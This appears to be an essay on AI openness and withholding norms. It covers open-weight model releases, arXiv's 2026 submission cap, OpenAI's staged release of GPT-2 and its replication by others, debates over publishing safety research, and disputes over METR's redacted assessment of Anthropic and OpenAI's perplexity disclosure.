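Chinese companies now supply many of the most popular open-weight models. After DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, other Chinese companies released more open models too. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold. Hugging Face (2026), which published these figures in March, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year.

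According to the same account, industry's share fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%. These figures understate the importance of companies, because many independents compress or adapt models that a company trained. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 such derivatives. Hugging Face also has an interest in the success of open models, and it acknowledges that automated systems inflate the download counts of small ones.

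Governments have reason to want open weights, which they can adapt to local data and run on domestic hardware without depending on a foreign company. In 2025, South Korea named five national champions to build competitive domestic models. American companies worry that customers will adopt Chinese models, so releases such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma have a competitive purpose.

Self-interest could explain all of this without a moral rule. According to studies reviewed by Osborne and colleagues, companies take part in open-source software mainly for strategic reasons, such as recruiting programmers, cutting costs, promoting open standards and improving their reputation. Critics accuse some companies of "open-washing", or calling a model open source when its licence or missing data means that it isn't. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source,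 made that complaint about Meta's LLaMA 2. Baidu also seems much more likely to have changed its position because of a competitor's success than for moral reasons.

The strategic explanation fits companies better. They release weights when it helps them, and they have become more secretive about data and computing even though the norm still favours disclosure. But the strategy partly depends on the norm, because a company gains goodwill by posing as open only if the people it hopes to recruit or sell to admire openness. Self-interest doesn't rule out a moral economy in Kohler's sense, since he thought the fly group's moral customs also served its members' own interests.

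Volunteers are better evidence that some people value openness for itself. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 70 countries helped build BLOOM, a multilingual language model released in 2022. Even they had mixed motives, including the chance to gain new skills and publications, and the French government paid for the computing.

### Too many papers

On 1 October 2026, arXiv restricted each submitter to two new papers a month, in every subject. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, but AI tools had put that limit in doubt. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

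Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while those to other categories roughly doubled, according to the Chinese technology reporter 闻乐 (2026). Part of the problem is "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several papers. Papers that moderators reject also count towards the monthly limit of two, because someone still has to review them.

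arXiv faces a version of the problem that worried Ben-David in 2001 about journals with no page limit. Storage is cheap, but arXiv depends on volunteers to moderate submissions. It has rationed submissions because it receives too many papers, unlike Morgan, who gave flies away when he had too many mutants. Anyone can still read everything on the site for free.

arXiv's submission cap may be easy to get around. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns submitting. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap.

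## When do AI researchers treat withholding as a duty?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued the story with a biologist from La Paz who had stumbled on a valley. OpenAI published a paper, some of its code and a much smaller version of the model. It said it withheld the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

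### Nine months in four stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own account of what followed. The February version had 124 million parameters, or weights, and models with more parameters generally write better. In May, OpenAI released a version with 355 million, along with sample outputs that others could use to build detectors. It released a 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI staged the release to see how people used each version before publishing the next, and to give researchers and the public time to prepare.

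OpenAI worried that people would generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. Its staff also told Shevlane that they expected progress to speed up and wanted publication norms to change before it really mattered, a motive that had little to do with this particular model. "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" a senior member recalled thinking. Google researchers had just listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting applications of a similar system. OpenAI was in a hurry because it would have had nothing left to withhold if Google had published first.

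OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues reported that some people there had discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage, but showed little technical understanding and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. OpenAI found no direct misuse, but warned that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

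The model's writing was convincing enough to be misused. Researchers at Cornell showed readers its best fake news stories. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, much the same as real *New York Times* articles. So the lack of misuse probably reflects the skills and interests of the people OpenAI could watch rather than a limit of the model. The lack of misuse also doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary, since nobody could download the full version for most of that time.

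### "Because you can too"

Staged release could only work if everyone else able to build such a model also held back. Shevlane thinks the field is badly organised for this. Researchers from nearly 500 organisations had papers at one big conference in 2020, and universities have little power to stop their staff from publishing. OpenAI also had little to threaten other researchers with, whereas fly geneticists could threaten to stop sending each other flies.

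In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used roughly $43,000 worth of computing time that Google gave him. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, spoke with him on a call the next day and explained how propagandists might use it. Leahy liked him and saw his point, but still leaned towards releasing the model.

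Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that does theoretical work on making superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris conceded that releasing this model would probably do little harm, but he argued that the important issue was how researchers would behave when a lab had something really dangerous. If a lab said it wanted more time, it ought to get it, and the field could start practising now. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person who refused to cooperate. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, so he gave up less than he had supposed.

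Others released theirs. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built a model called Grover to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. In May they published the training code and the smaller versions, and sent the largest to researchers who emailed to ask for it. Zellers vetted the applicants by googling their names. In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, posted a full-sized copy of GPT-2 under the title "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". Salesforce followed in September with a slightly larger model, which could write in the style of a Reddit page for conspiracy theories. A senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that these copies contributed to the decision to release the original in November.

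All of these teams trained their models on Google's cloud service, and Google gave the Brown students free computing time, as it had Leahy. According to Gokaslan, the company wanted researchers to publish papers that showed off its chips, which for a while were the easiest way to train such a model. NVIDIA, its competitor, soon published code for doing the same on NVIDIA hardware. Both companies made money by helping people build large models, though neither was trying to defeat OpenAI's plan.

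Even so, several companies held back. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 trained similar models and said they would follow OpenAI's lead on release. NVIDIA published its code but not its trained model, apparently to avoid bad press. Shevlane calls the result a partial success and estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded a model comparable to the full GPT-2.

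### What the critics resented

Many researchers thought OpenAI's announcement was hype. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now". University researchers already felt that company labs took too much of the credit. GPT-2's methods were ordinary, though the quality of its writing was new. Shevlane points out that a powerful new ability usually brings both credit and risk, so a lab can hardly warn people about its work without seeming to boast. His argument makes it more believable that OpenAI's warning was sincere, but it doesn't show that the warning was correct.

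Leahy's first suspicion was that safety was a pretext for secrecy. This doesn't fit GPT-2 well, because OpenAI released the full model for free within nine months. It fits GPT-3 somewhat better, because OpenAI was selling access to that model.

The objection that withholding was futile is stronger. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have trained a copy for under $10,000. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy could not protect a model they had already described. Leaks can also undermine staged releases. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

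A delay of a few months is useful if people use it to prepare, and its length depends partly on what researchers believe about it. Salesforce researchers argued, in a paper accompanying their model, that nobody can expect scientists to regulate themselves. Shevlane calls this arguably circular, because they used the claim to justify not restraining themselves.

Losing access bothered academics most. OpenAI chose four research groups as partners and made everyone else wait, and some researchers were annoyed that journalists had tried the model before they had. Zellers's university was offered a demonstration version that his colleagues considered useless for research. Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because defenders would have no way to respond when an adversary built one. A doctoral student at Berkeley broadly agreed with him but pointed out that "it's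 too late" if open testing shows that people can misuse a model.

This objection seems to me to have done the most damage to OpenAI's plan, since both the Grover team and the Brown students built their own models partly because they couldn't study OpenAI's. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed, as a remedy, that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't need to worry about a lab cutting them off for publishing unflattering results.

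The critics had an interest in openness, because researchers need models to write papers about, and one of Shevlane's interviewees called Grover a smart move academically. But they may also have been defending a moral rule, just as Thompson's crowds wanted cheap bread and sincerely believed they had a right to it. Zellers shared his largest model with other researchers on request, so he kept the rule that he accused OpenAI of breaking.

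It is easier to tell whether people treat a rule as a duty when following it means giving something up, and the best examples come from outside OpenAI. AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger but still followed OpenAI's schedule, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Leahy gave up the attention he had worked many hours to get. By the end, at least a few people outside OpenAI were treating withholding as a duty they owed to other researchers.

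In 2026 the leading labs don't usually intend to publish the weights of their strongest models at any stage. They sell access to some and keep others in-house. In December a minister told MPs that the UK's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He was answering a question based on the premise that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had paused the release of its next one. He did not say whether it had.

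### Safety research that helps everyone

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that it would publish less for safety reasons, but that sharing safety research would become more important. Many safety researchers accept both a duty to withhold and a duty to share. They want every lab to have the best safety methods, but they don't want to speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable. These duties can conflict because the same result can improve safety and speed up capabilities research.

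MIRI took the most cautious position. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that results would stay private unless someone made a case for releasing them. MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles of intelligent systems, which might help people build more powerful ones. Soares also wanted his researchers to think without stopping to ask whether each idea was safe to publish. He accepted that the policy would make it harder to recruit people and find collaborators. Two years later MIRI reported that the research had largely failed. Because the work was private, outsiders couldn't judge whether it was promising or learn much from its failure.

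A similar dispute broke out in 2023 over interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Soares supported the work but argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should stop publishing if they came to understand models well enough to improve them significantly. Interpretability had already helped model design in a small way. Anthropic researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated sequence and continue it, and Stanford researchers then used a test based on this finding when they designed H3, a new type of language model. But one test didn't speed up progress much, and people who want to build better models have many other sources of ideas.

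In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended publishing most work widely, but if a result had high potential to advance AI capabilities, they recommended first showing it to a small circle of trusted people and organisations. This is sensible, but somebody has to choose the circle and predict what a finding will be useful for, which is hard with basic research.

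Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, criticize how this community decides what to believe. They examine its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that these practices reinforce one another and fuse members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge. This can be interpreted as something close to a moral economy in Daston's sense. Their argument also suggests a risk in circulating work privately, because trusted readers will tend to be people who already share the author's assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues don't show that the community's claims are wrong, and a group with strong convictions may still be right.

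In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up progress, but that it shares much of its safety work. This duty is convenient for a company that sells AI models, since a competitor without such scruples would keep the same results secret.

### Taking METR's word for it

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also thought, with much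 uncertainty, that AI caused most of the speed-up.

Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, which makes the redactions matter more, because readers might have interpreted it differently.

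Daston's natural philosophers also had to rely on testimony, but the academicians in Paris could try to make Bernoulli's barometer glow. Here readers have to trust METR's judgement, and trust that Anthropic showed METR what mattered. A good reason to believe METR is that it is willing to contradict the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, and the 2021 proposal for a neutral board was meant to reduce that kind of dependence.

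British MPs did not want to rely on METR's word alone, so Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and saying the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

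I think Byrne has the stronger argument. The worry that rivals will learn something is a reason not to publish the information, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a few MPs in confidence. A leak is possible, and Anthropic may consider the information too dangerous to risk one, but White does not argue that in the letter. White also gives the commercial and safety reasons in the same sentence, so an outsider can't tell how much each counted.

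### A number that rivals would like to know

OpenAI made the opposite choice about one sensitive measurement. On 22 November, its chief scientist published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on how well the company's models predict text before it trains them further into assistants. The measure is called perplexity. Roughly, a model has a perplexity of ten if it is as unsure about the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

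Pachocki admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought it was more urgent for the industry to agree on shared safety measures. He proposed perplexity as a common yardstick. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the data on 13 models to calculate how fast the loss was falling. They found that it had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

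People who follow the labs closely were grateful for the disclosure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called it "great and rare transparency". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing the information "at a real cost to itself", and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that this was more than Anthropic had done. Fast progress is also good publicity, so OpenAI probably sacrificed less than it seems. Still, it gave its rivals the kind of information that Anthropic was withholding, and cited safety as its reason for doing so.

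Outsiders can redo METR's arithmetic on these figures, but they can't repeat the measurements, because OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase. Pachocki presented the figures as a first step towards shared safety standards, and a shared standard would need a test that people outside the company can run.
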